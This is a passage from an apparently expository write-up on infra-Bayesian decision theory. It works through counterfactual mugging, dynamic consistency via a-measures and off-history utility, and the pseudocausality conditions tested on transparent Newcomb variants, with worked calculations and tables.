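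Their agent may randomise. It one-boxes with some probability p, and the predictor responds to p itself. A predictor with accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfection, expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Dividing by the highest payoff, $11, gives an expected utility of

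[ 1 + 10(1 − α) + p(20α − 11) ] / 11

The sign of 20α − 11 determines the best policy. The agent should always one-box if α is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected utility of 0.5. Aryal and colleagues averaged their simulation results over 1,000 episodes, and the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy they simulated.

The experiment confirms that an agent gets the right answer if it evaluates whole policies and knows how the predictor responds to them. It does not test the Nirvana trick, since the agent had nothing to learn about the predictor and the program left no prediction for Murphy to choose. Aryal and colleagues report that the direct method also finds the best policy in several related games, including Death in Damascus, in which Death waits in the city where he expects the agent to go. Some of these games require the agent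 to randomise, which the direct method allows but the 2020 construction allows only through a random number generator in the environment.

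## Why the agent keeps to its plan after an observation

The calculations for Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail give the value of each policy before anything has happened. An agent that observes something partway through may want to choose again, and the policy that looked best at the start may now look bad. Counterfactual mugging is the standard example.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem with a prize of $10,000, rather than the $1 million mentioned earlier. Omega still asks for $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and pays out on tails only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. It is honest and predicts correctly, and the agent knows this. (Nesov's own coin works the other way round, with the request on tails.)

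With this prize, an agent that would pay gains 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, even though an agent that pays after the coin has landed heads loses $100 and gains nothing.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could bind itself to pay, for example by signing a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Nesov excludes this by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss, and also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again. The agent will therefore pay only if its own way of making decisions leads it to. Whether paying is rational is a separate question from whether an infra-Bayesian agent pays.

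Let gaining $10,000 have utility 1 and losing $100 have utility 0. Ending with no change then has utility 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. The infra-Bayesian treatment assumes that the agent starts with a hypothesis that describes the whole game, including the toss. Before the coin falls, the two policies are worth:

paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

refusing: 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.0099

Murphy can pair either policy with either prediction, as in XOR blackmail. If Omega wrongly predicts that a payer will refuse, the payer contradicts the prediction on heads, which is worth 1, and receives nothing on tails, which is worth 0.0099. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.50495. If Omega wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, the refuser contradicts the prediction on heads and receives the prize on tails. Both outcomes are worth 1, so the expected value is 1.

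| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.50495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Murphy does best by predicting correctly, so the worst cases equal the true values, and the agent plans to pay.

### What conditioning loses

Suppose the coin lands heads. A Bayesian agent would condition on this by discarding the tails branch and scaling the probability of the heads branch up to 1. If the infra-Bayesian agent did the same to each copy of the game, paying would get it 0 in the copy where Omega predicted payment and 1, for the contradiction, in the copy where Omega predicted refusal, so its worst case would be 0. Refusing would get it 1 in the first copy, again for the contradiction, and 0.0099 in the second, so its worst case would be 0.0099. The agent would therefore refuse, even though it had planned to pay. A correct Omega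 would foresee this and give it nothing on tails.

An agent can avoid the problem by choosing a policy at the start and never reconsidering it. In the 2025 version, the agent picks one policy for all its episodes and has no need to update. But an agent that cannot work out its response to every possible observation in advance has to decide some responses later. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel therefore looked for a way to update that would leave the agent's ranking of its options unchanged, a property called dynamic consistency.

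Conditioning each distribution separately loses two pieces of information that the agent needs. One is how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one allowed distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the agent treats the two alike after conditioning. The agent can keep this information by removing the branches that did not occur without rescaling the remaining probabilities. The result is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1.

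The agent also has to keep a record of the value of the discarded branches, which is called off-history utility. A measure with a total of 0.01 can provide a utility of at most 0.01, so without this record it would usually look like the worst case. Murphy would then favour it because it gave the observation a low probability, even though most of the original distribution's value lay in the branches that the update removed.

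### A-measures and the update rule

An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure over outcomes, and b is a number, never negative, that records utility the agent counts regardless of what happens from now on. Its value is

value of (m, b) = Σ m(x) U(x) + b

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Before any observation, m is normally an ordinary probability distribution and b is 0. A contribution can also be written as an a-measure, with its missing probability as b, since a contradiction is worth 1.

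When the agent observes a history h, it changes every a-measure in its set as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to outcomes that begin with h, b + Σ m(x) U(x) over all other outcomes)

The agent keeps the part of m consistent with the observation, without scaling it up, and moves the utility of the rest into b. The full rule then subtracts one constant from every b and divides all the a-measures by another, so that values again run from 0 to 1. Because the same constants apply to the whole set, this step doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

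With the infinite reward of the 2020 treatment, a contradiction in a discarded branch would make b infinite. Before applying the rule, the agent therefore drops any a-measure that contains such a contradiction, since Murphy would never have chosen that a-measure anyway.

Kosoy and Appel reported finding no earlier work on sets of distributions that added a term like b to make updating dynamically consistent.

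### Updating on heads

In counterfactual mugging, the two copies of the game leave the same measure on heads but have very different off-history utilities:

| | Measure on heads | b, from the tails branch |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted payment | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Omega predicted refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495 |

If the agent now pays, its value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the copy where Omega predicted payment, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.00495 = 0.50495 in the other, where paying is a contradiction. If it refuses, its values in the same two copies are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.00495 = 0.0099. The worst cases are 0.5 for paying and 0.0099 for refusing, as they were before the toss, so the agent pays.

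The agent's action on heads cannot change b within any copy. The action still matters because Murphy knows the agent's policy when choosing between the copies. If the agent refuses, Murphy can choose the copy in which Omega predicted refusal, and that copy's low b reduces the value of refusing.

The measure can also keep the agent to its plan, as it does in Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in a desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. The prediction is right 99% of the time. Dying has utility 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. Suppose the belief function lists the outcomes for each policy, without separate copies for the predictions. A traveller who would pay then survives with probability 0.99, and one who would not pay survives with probability 0.01.

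The traveller reaches the city and updates on being alive. The branch in which the traveller died has utility 0, so b is 0 under both policies. The measure of the surviving branch is 0.99 if the policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse. Paying therefore has value 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing has value 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the traveller pays. Conditioning would scale both measures up to 1, so the traveller would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse.

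### Off-history utility without a predictor

An infra-Bayesian agent may need b even when nobody predicts what it will do. A Bayesian agent in an ordinary environment doesn't, because its single distribution gives the discarded branches one fixed value, which adds the same amount to the value of every action still available. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions, and the discarded branches can be worth more under one than under another. This can change which distribution is the worst case.

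Kosoy and Appel illustrated this with a small game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in:

- In the matching environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the reversing environment, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

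The best policy is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This is worth 0.5 in the matching environment and 0.75 in the reversing one, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 and 0.25 respectively, so its worst case is 0.25. The other two policies, which say "heads" when the coin lands tails, each have a worst case of 0.25 or less.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions on heads, the words tie, because each gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If it keeps b, it also counts the value of its policy on tails, which was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the matching environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the reversing one.

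| After heads, the agent says | Matching environment | Reversing environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The tie is gone, and the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

### The dynamic consistency theorem

Kosoy and Appel proved in 2020 that this agreement holds in general. Suppose two complete policies differ only in their continuations, meaning their plans for what to do after a history h. Given a hypothesis and a utility function, if the updated agent considers one continuation better than, worse than, or exactly as good as the other, then it would have ranked the two policies the same way at the start.

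The proof rests on an equation that links the two points of view. Let V(σ) be the worst-case value, at the start, of the complete policy that uses continuation σ after h. Let V_h(σ) be the value of σ after the update. Then

V(σ) = c + P × V_h(σ)

where c and P do not depend on σ. As long as P is positive, a higher V_h(σ) always means a higher V(σ).

The equation holds because the update only rearranges the terms of a sum. Before the observation, the value of a distribution is the utility it yields after h plus the utility it yields elsewhere. The update moves the second part into b without changing the total, so Murphy chooses the lowest of the same numbers as before. The constants c and P come from the final rescaling.

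The constant c is the worst-case value if everything after h is worth 0. P is the difference between c and the best worst-case value the agent could have if everything after h were worth 1. For a hypothesis with a single ordinary environment, P is the probability of h. In general, P is better understood as the amount at stake after h.

In counterfactual mugging, P can differ greatly from a probability. The calculation is simplest with the 2020 treatment's infinite reward, under which Murphy never mispredicts. If everything after heads is worth 0, the worst case is that of a refuser, who gets 0.00495 from the tails branch. If everything after heads is worth 1, the best policy is to pay, which also wins the prize on tails and has a value of 1. So P is 1 − 0.00495 = 0.99505, although the probability of heads is only 0.5. After rescaling, paying is worth about 0.4975 and refusing about 0.0050,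 so paying still ranks above refusing.

When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it also multiplies the weight of each one by its P, where a Bayesian agent would use the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. If P is 0 for one hypothesis, then under that hypothesis nothing the agent does after h can change its worst case. The weight of that hypothesis becomes 0, and the agent acts on the hypotheses under which its choices matter. If P is 0 for all of them, the update is undefined, much as a Bayesian agent cannot condition on an event to which it gave probability zero.

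The theorem also applies to repeated observations, because updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once. It covers hypotheses that violate pseudocausality too, since it concerns belief functions and doesn't require the hypothesis to be a set of environments. It does not show that the agent's hypothesis is correct, or that the agent would have acted well on branches that did not occur.

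### Observations and actions

The agent thus counts a branch at its real utility even after an observation rules it out, but it assigns a contradiction a utility of 1. Counterfactual mugging shows what would go wrong if the agent used the same rule for both.

If, after heads, the agent counted the tails branch as 1 under either prediction, b would be 0.5 in both copies. Paying would have a worst case of 0.5 and refusing a worst case of 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 = 0.50495, so the agent would refuse. It would also refuse if it counted the tails branch as 0, because the worst cases would be 0 for paying and 0.00495 for refusing. Both constants remove the difference between a tails branch with the prize and one without it, which only the real utility preserves.

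Now suppose the agent counted contradictions at their real payoffs. If it paid, Murphy would choose the case where Omega had expected it to refuse. The agent would then lose $100 on heads and get nothing on tails, which is worth 0.00495. Refusing would still have a worst case of 0.0099, so the agent would refuse in this case too.

The two cases are treated differently because the agent learns something in one and only supposes something in the other. When it observes heads, it learns which of two real possibilities has occurred. It cared about the tails branch before the toss, and it must keep counting that branch at the same value if its ranking is to stay the same. When it evaluates the option of paying, it supposes that it pays. Under that supposition, an outcome in which it refuses is impossible, so Murphy should not be able to use that outcome against it.

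### What the agent has to know

A Bayesian agent can compute its new beliefs from its prior and the observation. To update, an infra-Bayesian agent also needs its utility function and its off-history policy, meaning everything it would have done on the branches that did not occur. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same hypotheses and observations can therefore end up with different beliefs because their utility functions differ.

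This makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, since the agent has no decision to make on tails, but it matters in the coin-naming game. Suppose the agent would have made the mistake of saying "heads" if the coin had landed tails. Its b is then 0 in the matching environment and still 0.25 in the reversing one. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25, while saying "tails" has a worst case of 0. The better answer has switched from "tails" to "heads" because of what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. If the agent wrongly believed that it would have said "tails" in that case, it would now choose "tails", which has a worst case of 0.

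The number of such branches grows quickly. After 20 observations with two possible results each, more than a million sequences could have occurred, and the agent has observed only one of them. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that real agents do not know their entire off-history policy, and they present the requirement as part of a theoretical ideal.

One reader questioned whether an agent with limited computing power should aim for full dynamic consistency. The strongest arguments for it involve Dutch books, which are series of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. These arguments depend on the agent returning to a situation much like the one it started in. An agent that keeps meeting new situations and revising its picture of the world may never return to such a situation, and accepting a small amount of inconsistency might then be better than using computation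 to avoid it.

Kosoy replied that there is little reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but agreed that practical learning algorithms might use a simpler update. Kosoy suspects that an agent could forget everything except the current state and lose only a little expected utility, if it can observe the state and can get from any state to any other. The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging as Nesov described it, because the agent meets Omega only once and cannot return to the state before the meeting.

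## Pseudocausality: whether a wrong prediction can be exposed

In XOR blackmail, a letter may arrive whichever policy the blackmailer expects, so the agent always has some chance of testing the prediction. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a wrong prediction can prevent the agent from reaching the one situation where its action would expose the error. Kosoy and Appel's pseudocausality condition is meant to exclude problems where this can happen.

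### Two versions of the transparent problem

The boxes hold the same amounts as before, but the agent now sees whether the second box holds the million before choosing. Omega predicts perfectly. "One-boxing" still means taking only that box, even when it is empty. The agent has four policies: always one-box, one-box only if the box is empty, one-box only if the box is full, or always two-box.

Omega's rule can take two forms. In the empty-box version, Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. In the full-box version, Omega fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. With a correct prediction, the policies lead to these results:

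| Policy | Empty-box version | Full-box version |
|---|---|---|
| One-box always | full box, $1,000,000 | full box, $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | full box, $1,001,000 | empty box, $0 |
| One-box only if full | empty box, $1,000 | full box, $1,000,000 |
| Two-box always | empty box, $1,000 | empty box, $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it gets $1,000 in either version. Under a perfect predictor, each policy makes one of the two observations impossible, so EDT's conditional probabilities given that observation are undefined.

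For IBDT, the evidence here consists of calculations. Aryal and colleagues ran their agent only on the version with an opaque box.

### The empty-box version

Dividing the dollar amounts by 1,001,000 again makes $1,001,000 worth 1, $1 million worth 0.999 and $1,000 worth 0.001. The agent's hypothesis contains four copies of the game, one for each policy Omega might have predicted. Each column below is one copy, and ⊥ marks a contradiction, which is worth 1.

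| Agent's policy | Predicted: one-box always | Predicted: only if empty | Predicted: only if full | Predicted: two-box always | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box always | 0.999 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0.999 |
| One-box only if empty | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 |
| One-box only if full | 0.999 | ⊥ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two-box always | ⊥ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The agent chooses the best policy, which is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. This policy looks strange because an agent that followed it on seeing an empty box would get nothing and forgo $1,000. But because the agent would do this, Omega never shows it an empty box. If Murphy picks a copy in which Omega predicted that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, the agent sees an empty box, takes only that box, and contradicts the prediction.

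In every row, the worst case equals what the agent gets when Omega predicts correctly, but some wrong predictions escape detection. Suppose the agent always two-boxes and Omega wrongly predicts that it would one-box on seeing an empty box. Omega then fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes, as Omega predicted it would on seeing a full one. The agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000, and nothing reveals the error. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full can get $1 million through a similar error. Murphy doesn't choose either error, because both help the agent.

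### The full-box version

No policy earns $1,001,000 in the full-box version, so $1 million can have utility 1, $1,000 utility 0.001 and $0 utility 0.

| Agent's policy | Predicted: one-box always | Predicted: only if empty | Predicted: only if full | Predicted: two-box always | Worst case | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box always | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⊥ | 0 | 1 |
| One-box only if empty | ⊥ | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 | 0 |
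| One-box only if full | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Two-box always | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Two policies have a true value of 1, but the agent values one at 0 and the other at 0.001. The latter policy is to one-box only if the box is full. Murphy picks the copy in which Omega predicted that the agent would always two-box, so the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent's policy differs from the predicted one only when the box is full. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction.

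An agent that always one-boxes does even worse under Murphy. Murphy picks the copy in which Omega expected the agent to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. The agent finds the box empty, takes only that box, as Omega predicted, and gets nothing.

IBDT therefore gives the same top value, 0.001, to both policies that two-box when the box is empty, although one earns $1 million and the other $1,000. It also ranks always two-boxing above always one-boxing, although their true values are 0.001 and 1 respectively.

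The guarantee still holds, since an agent that follows either of the top two policies gets at least $1,000. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of one-boxing on a full box, a real Omega fills the box and the agent gets far more than it planned for. If it breaks the tie the other way, it finds an empty box, as it expected, and sees no sign that it could have had $1 million.

A larger reward for contradictions would not help, because the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has no chance of exposing the wrong prediction. Even the infinite reward in the 2020 treatment works only if that chance is above zero.

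The agent has reason to consider a wrong prediction even though Omega is perfect by assumption. The hypothesis excludes wrong predictions only by having them lead to contradictions, and if Omega wrongly expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty, nothing the agent does then produces a contradiction.

### Three definitions

Kosoy and Appel introduced pseudocausality in 2020, Appel reformulated it in 2021, and the 2025 version uses a third condition. All three exclude the full-box version, but they give different results on some other problems.

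The 2020 condition compares the sets of distributions that a belief function H allows under different policies. It applies to every pair of policies π and π′:

if μ is in H(π), and π′ could produce every destiny to which μ gives positive probability, then μ is also in H(π′)

If two policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under μ, the condition requires that μ be possible under both policies or under neither. What the agent would do in those situations therefore cannot affect whether μ is possible.

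The full-box version violates this. An agent that always two-boxes is certain to see an empty box and take both boxes. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full could produce the same destiny, but a perfect Omega never lets that happen. Satisfying the condition would require adding this bad outcome to the second agent's set, as the construction with four copies does.

Appel's 2021 condition compares values. Suppose Omega predicts π but the agent follows π′. Any destiny that π′ could not have produced becomes a contradiction and counts as 1. The condition requires, for all π and π′ and for every utility function U between 0 and 1,

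value of following π′ when Omega predicts π ≥ value of following π′ when Omega predicts π′

where both sides are worst-case values. In other words, Murphy gains nothing by mispredicting the agent. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, a prediction of always two-boxing gives 0.001 on the left, while a correct prediction gives 1 on the right, so the full-box version violates this condition too.

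How strict the 2021 condition is depends on the value of a contradiction. If that value is infinite, any chance of exposure makes the left side infinite, so the condition reduces to the 2020 one. If the value is 1, exposure also has to be likely enough to outweigh the harm the wrong prediction does.

The 2025 condition concerns only policies that are optimal when Omega predicts correctly. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* with the following property:

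if π* could produce every destiny that has positive probability under some policy π, then π is also optimal

If a problem lacks this property, then for each optimal policy, Murphy can have Omega predict some worse policy without risk of exposure. The agent then follows the optimal policy but gets the results of the worse one. In the full-box version, an agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty can get the results of always two-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes can get the results of a policy that two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty. These are the only two optimal policies, so the full-box version lacks the property.

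### Where the definitions disagree

The empty-box version fails the 2020 condition. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty is certain to see a full box and take both boxes. An agent that always two-boxes would also take both if it saw a full box, but the problem doesn't allow that destiny for it, because Omega leaves its box empty.

This problem passes the 2025 condition. The only optimal policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Each of the other three policies leads to one-boxing on a full box or two-boxing on an empty one, and the optimal policy can't produce either outcome. An agent that follows the optimal policy therefore exposes every wrong prediction that would change its payoff.

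The two conditions give different results because exposure depends on which policy Omega predicts and which one the agent follows. If Omega predicts always two-boxing and the agent one-boxes only if the box is empty, the agent sees an empty box and exposes the error by one-boxing. With the two policies swapped, the agent sees a full box, where both policies two-box, so the error stays hidden. The 2020 condition forbids hidden errors in either direction, while the 2025 condition forbids only those that could lower the value of an optimal policy to that of a worse one.

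The narrower test is enough to protect the agent's choice from errors that can never be exposed. Allowing Murphy more predictions can lower a policy's worst case but never raise it. Such an error therefore changes nothing if it favours the agent, and if it harms a suboptimal policy, it only makes that policy look worse. These errors can change the agent's choice only if they harm every optimal policy.

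The empty-box version fails the 2021 condition as written, because the condition covers every utility function, including that of an agent that likes to see empty boxes. A hidden error that fills the box harms such an agent. If the condition covered only the payoffs above, the empty-box version would pass, since no wrong prediction gives the agent less than the correct one. A problem that specified a liking for empty boxes as the agent's utility would fail the 2025 condition too.

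The 2021 condition is very strict when a contradiction is worth only 1, because it must hold for every utility function. Consider counterfactual mugging with a fair coin and a utility function that gives 0 to "tails and no prize" and 1 to everything else. If Omega correctly predicts that the agent will pay, the agent gets 1. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent gets 1 on heads, from the contradiction, and 0 on tails, for an average of 0.5. Murphy would gain from mispredicting, so the condition fails. An agent that cares only about money, and prefers more of it, cannot have this utility function, and for such an agent the inequality always holds in this problem.

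An unfair coin shows a further difference between the conditions. Suppose it lands heads 1% of the time and the problem is otherwise unchanged. Let the $10,000 prize be worth 1, no change be worth 0.0099, and losing $100 be worth 0. Paying is worth 0.99 if Omega predicts correctly, but if Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, it is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.0198. Murphy therefore chooses the wrong prediction, and the agent undervalues paying by a factor of fifty. The agent still pays, because refusing is worth only 0.0099.

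The table shows which problems satisfy each condition, with a contradiction worth 1 in both of the 2021 columns.

| Problem | 2020 | 2021, every utility function | 2021, the agent's own utility | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| XOR blackmail | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, 1% heads | yes | no | no | yes |
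| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | no | no | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | no | no | no | no |

When the 2021 condition holds for the agent's own utility function, every policy's worst case equals its true value, so the agent chooses correctly in a single episode. The unfair coin shows that it can also choose correctly when the condition fails. The 2025 condition is easier to meet, because it requires only that a harmful error have some chance of exposure, however small. It therefore does not guarantee the right choice in a single episode, and the 2025 theorem that relies on it concerns repeated play.

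### What the hidden state records

In 2021 Appel also classified belief functions as causal, pseudocausal or acausal, according to what a model's hidden state must record to reproduce them.

For a causal belief function, the state is an environment, which is a rule that determines the observation after each possible sequence of actions. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but every environment specifies an observation after every action, so contradictions never arise. The policy affects what happens only through the actions it produces. The choice between two arms in the first section is causal. So is Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a perfect Omega, since its belief function is equivalent to that of an ordinary environment.

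A pseudocausal belief function needs only a destiny as its state, and a destiny already includes the agent's actions. If the agent acts as the destiny specifies, the destiny's next observation follows. Otherwise, there is a contradiction. The agent influences what happens by making bad destinies contradictory, so that Murphy has to avoid them. In XOR blackmail, an agent that refuses to pay contradicts every destiny in which a letter arrives and the agent pays. An environment could not represent this problem because the letter's probability depends on the agent's policy even though the letter arrives before the agent acts.

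With an acausal belief function, a state consists of a destiny and the policy that produced it. Before anything happens, the agent updates on its own policy, and every state with a different policy becomes a contradiction. In the full-box version, the troublesome state is one where the policy is to always two-box and the destiny is an empty box, both boxes taken and $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full rules out this state, even though its own actions would have fitted that destiny. The remaining outcome is that the box is full and the agent gets the million.

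| Kind | The state records | If the agent's action doesn't fit the state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | an environment | cannot happen | Newcomb's problem, opaque box |
| Pseudocausal | a destiny | contradiction | XOR blackmail |
| Acausal | a destiny and its policy | contradiction, and a different policy is enough to cause one | transparent boxes, full-box version |

The kinds are nested. Every causal belief function is also pseudocausal, and a model that records both the policy and the destiny can reproduce any belief function at all. (The example of XOR blackmail assumes the 2020 condition, or equivalently an infinite value for contradictions.)

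Kosoy and Appel required in 2020 that, even under an acausal hypothesis, changes to the policy in the very distant future have only a small effect on what happens now. For example, if Newcomb's problem is repeated, Omega may fill the box on the condition that the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds, but not on the condition that the agent will one-box forever, because a single change in an arbitrarily late round would then alter what is in the box now. Without some such restriction, an optimal policy might not exist.

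Appel proved that a modeller can turn a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one by replacing the contradiction with a Nirvana state that the agent can never leave, and that this preserves the value of every policy. The Nirvana trick therefore loses nothing that matters to the agent in pseudocausal problems.

Moving from acausal to pseudocausal is less safe. The modeller deletes the policy from the state and keeps the destiny. The result is always pseudocausal, but it no longer ties Omega's prediction to the policy the agent actually follows, so Omega may mispredict. In the full-box version, this deletion lowers the value of the policy "one-box only if the box is full" from 1 to 0.001.

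### Why a richer state does not help

Appel proved in 2021 that adding more to the hidden state cannot produce a working model of the full-box version. The hidden state in the 2025 version already contains the predicted policy, and the proof rules out fixing the model by adding Omega's reasoning, the history of its past predictions, or anything else.

The theorem concerns infra-POMDPs, models like the one in the 2025 version, where Murphy picks the starting state and the result of each action. To unroll an infra-POMDP, one lets a policy play against it for infinitely many steps and records only the actions and observations. Doing this for every policy yields a belief function. According to the theorem, this belief function is pseudocausal in the 2021 sense if the rule for moving between states is well behaved.

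"Well behaved" covers several technical conditions which ensure that unrolling the model forever gives a definite result. For example, a small change in the utility function must not grow from step to step, and a payoff the agent is sure to receive must not shrink as it passes through the model. Contradictions satisfy these conditions, so the theorem applies to models that use contradictions. The unrolled values may need rescaling to run from 0 to 1, but this does not affect the agent's choice.

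To see why the theorem holds, suppose Murphy has a plan for an agent that follows π and keeps it when the agent follows π′ instead. The model responds only to actions, so it behaves identically as long as the two policies prescribe the same actions. Once they differ, the outcome may change, but its value is at most 1, and the 2021 condition counts those destinies as exactly 1. Murphy's plan for π therefore gives an agent that follows π′ no more than the left side of the inequality, and his best plan against π′ cannot give it more.

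This argument does not depend on what the state records. Because the full-box version isn't pseudocausal, no well-behaved infra-POMDP unrolls to its belief function. Unrolling instead gives a hypothesis in which Omega can mispredict the agent without the error ever being exposed.

The theorem covers only models that the policy affects through its actions. The acausal model is therefore not a counterexample, even though Appel wrote it as an infra-POMDP. The agent updates the starting state on its own policy before unrolling, so the policy affects the model before any action has occurred.

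Appel also proved that if a model has no contradictions, so that every action leads to an ordinary set of probability distributions, its unrolled belief function is causal. Models with contradictions can therefore represent some non-causal problems, but only if those problems are pseudocausal.

One reader took the failure on transparent boxes as a sign that the theory deals with the statistics of an environment and not its inner workings, and suggested that an agent should ask what logically makes its program succeed. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems, so an agent should be able to learn them from much less experience than trial and error would take. But Kosoy saw some truth in the criticism, because an agent's beliefs have to take a form that it can learn, and it cannot start with a complete set of logical relationships. On this view,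 the condition results partly from the need to learn from experience, though that does not make the agent's choice in the full-box version any better.

### A rule of thumb

Kosoy and Appel offered an informal way to tell which problems with perfect predictors the construction can handle. The construction works when the agent makes a bad situation worse to keep it from arising, but fails when the agent makes a good situation worse so that it can arise.

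The two transparent versions fit this description closely. In one, the agent is willing to one-box on seeing an empty box, a bad outcome, even though this means giving up the last $1,000. That willingness ensures that it never sees an empty box. If Omega wrongly expects it to two-box, the box will be empty, and the agent can prove Omega wrong by one-boxing. In the other version, the agent gives up $1,000 on seeing a full box, a good outcome, so that Omega will fill it. If Omega wrongly expects it to two-box in that case, the box will be empty, and the agent cannot show what it would have done with a full one.

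Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the full-box version if the driver predicts perfectly. The traveller wants to reach the city, and paying the driver makes that outcome only slightly worse, but the driver takes the traveller there only if he predicts payment. If the hypothesis contains one copy for each prediction, Murphy picks the copy in which the driver expects no payment. The traveller then dies in the desert, with utility 0, and has no chance to contradict the prediction. Paying and not paying therefore have the same worst-case utility of 0, although the policy of paying actually yields 0.4.

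The rule does not cover every problem. In counterfactual mugging, paying makes a bad situation worse without preventing it, since the coin lands heads half the time under any policy. The agent pays on heads to gain on tails. The construction still works because heads always has some chance of occurring, and the agent's action on heads tests the prediction. When the rule leaves a problem unclear, the test is whether a wrong prediction that harms the agent also removes every situation in which the agent would act against it. Even a small chance that Omega fills the box by mistake changes the answer for the full-box version.

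## Handling a perfect predictor that cannot be caught out

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, the agent can prove Omega wrong only by taking one box when it sees the million. But if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, it leaves the million out, so the agent never gets the chance to disprove the prediction. Kosoy and Appel described three ways around this in 2020. A modeller can give the agent a real chance of seeing a full box whatever Omega predicts, treat that chance as infinitely small but not zero, or drop the requirement that environments respond only to actions.

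### Intentions that sometimes misfire

Learning agents often explore, meaning they occasionally take an action they would not otherwise choose. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent forms an intention, and a biased coin flip then determines whether it explores by doing the opposite. Omega predicts the agent's intention and knows how the coin lands. When the agent is about to explore, Omega therefore expects the opposite of the intended action and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. A contradiction occurs whenever the agent's intention differs from the one Omega predicted.

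Suppose the agent intends to one-box only if the box is full, and Omega wrongly predicts that it intends to two-box whatever it sees. Usually the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, which hides the error. When the coin triggers exploration, Omega expects the agent's two-boxing to turn into one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent then sees the million and intends to take one box, which contradicts the prediction even though the coin makes the agent take both.

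The agent's exploration would achieve nothing if Omega ignored the coin. Omega would then leave the box empty every time it predicted two-boxing, and the agent would never form an intention in front of a full box.

The table shows the results if the agent explores 1% of the time. An exploring agent can take both boxes when both contain money, so $1,001,000 again has utility 1.

| Intended policy | Value if Omega predicts correctly | Worst case if a contradiction is worth 1 |
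|---|---|---|
| One-box always | 0.98902 | 0.01000 |
| One-box only if empty | 0.00999 | 0.00999 |
| One-box only if full | 0.98901 | 0.01099 |
| Two-box always | 0.01098 | 0.01098 |

With the infinite reward of the 2020 treatment, Murphy never mispredicts, because every wrong prediction now has some chance of being exposed. The values in the middle column therefore apply, and the agent always intends to one-box, even when the box is empty. It finds the box empty only when the coin is about to reverse its intention, so it ends up taking the $1,000.

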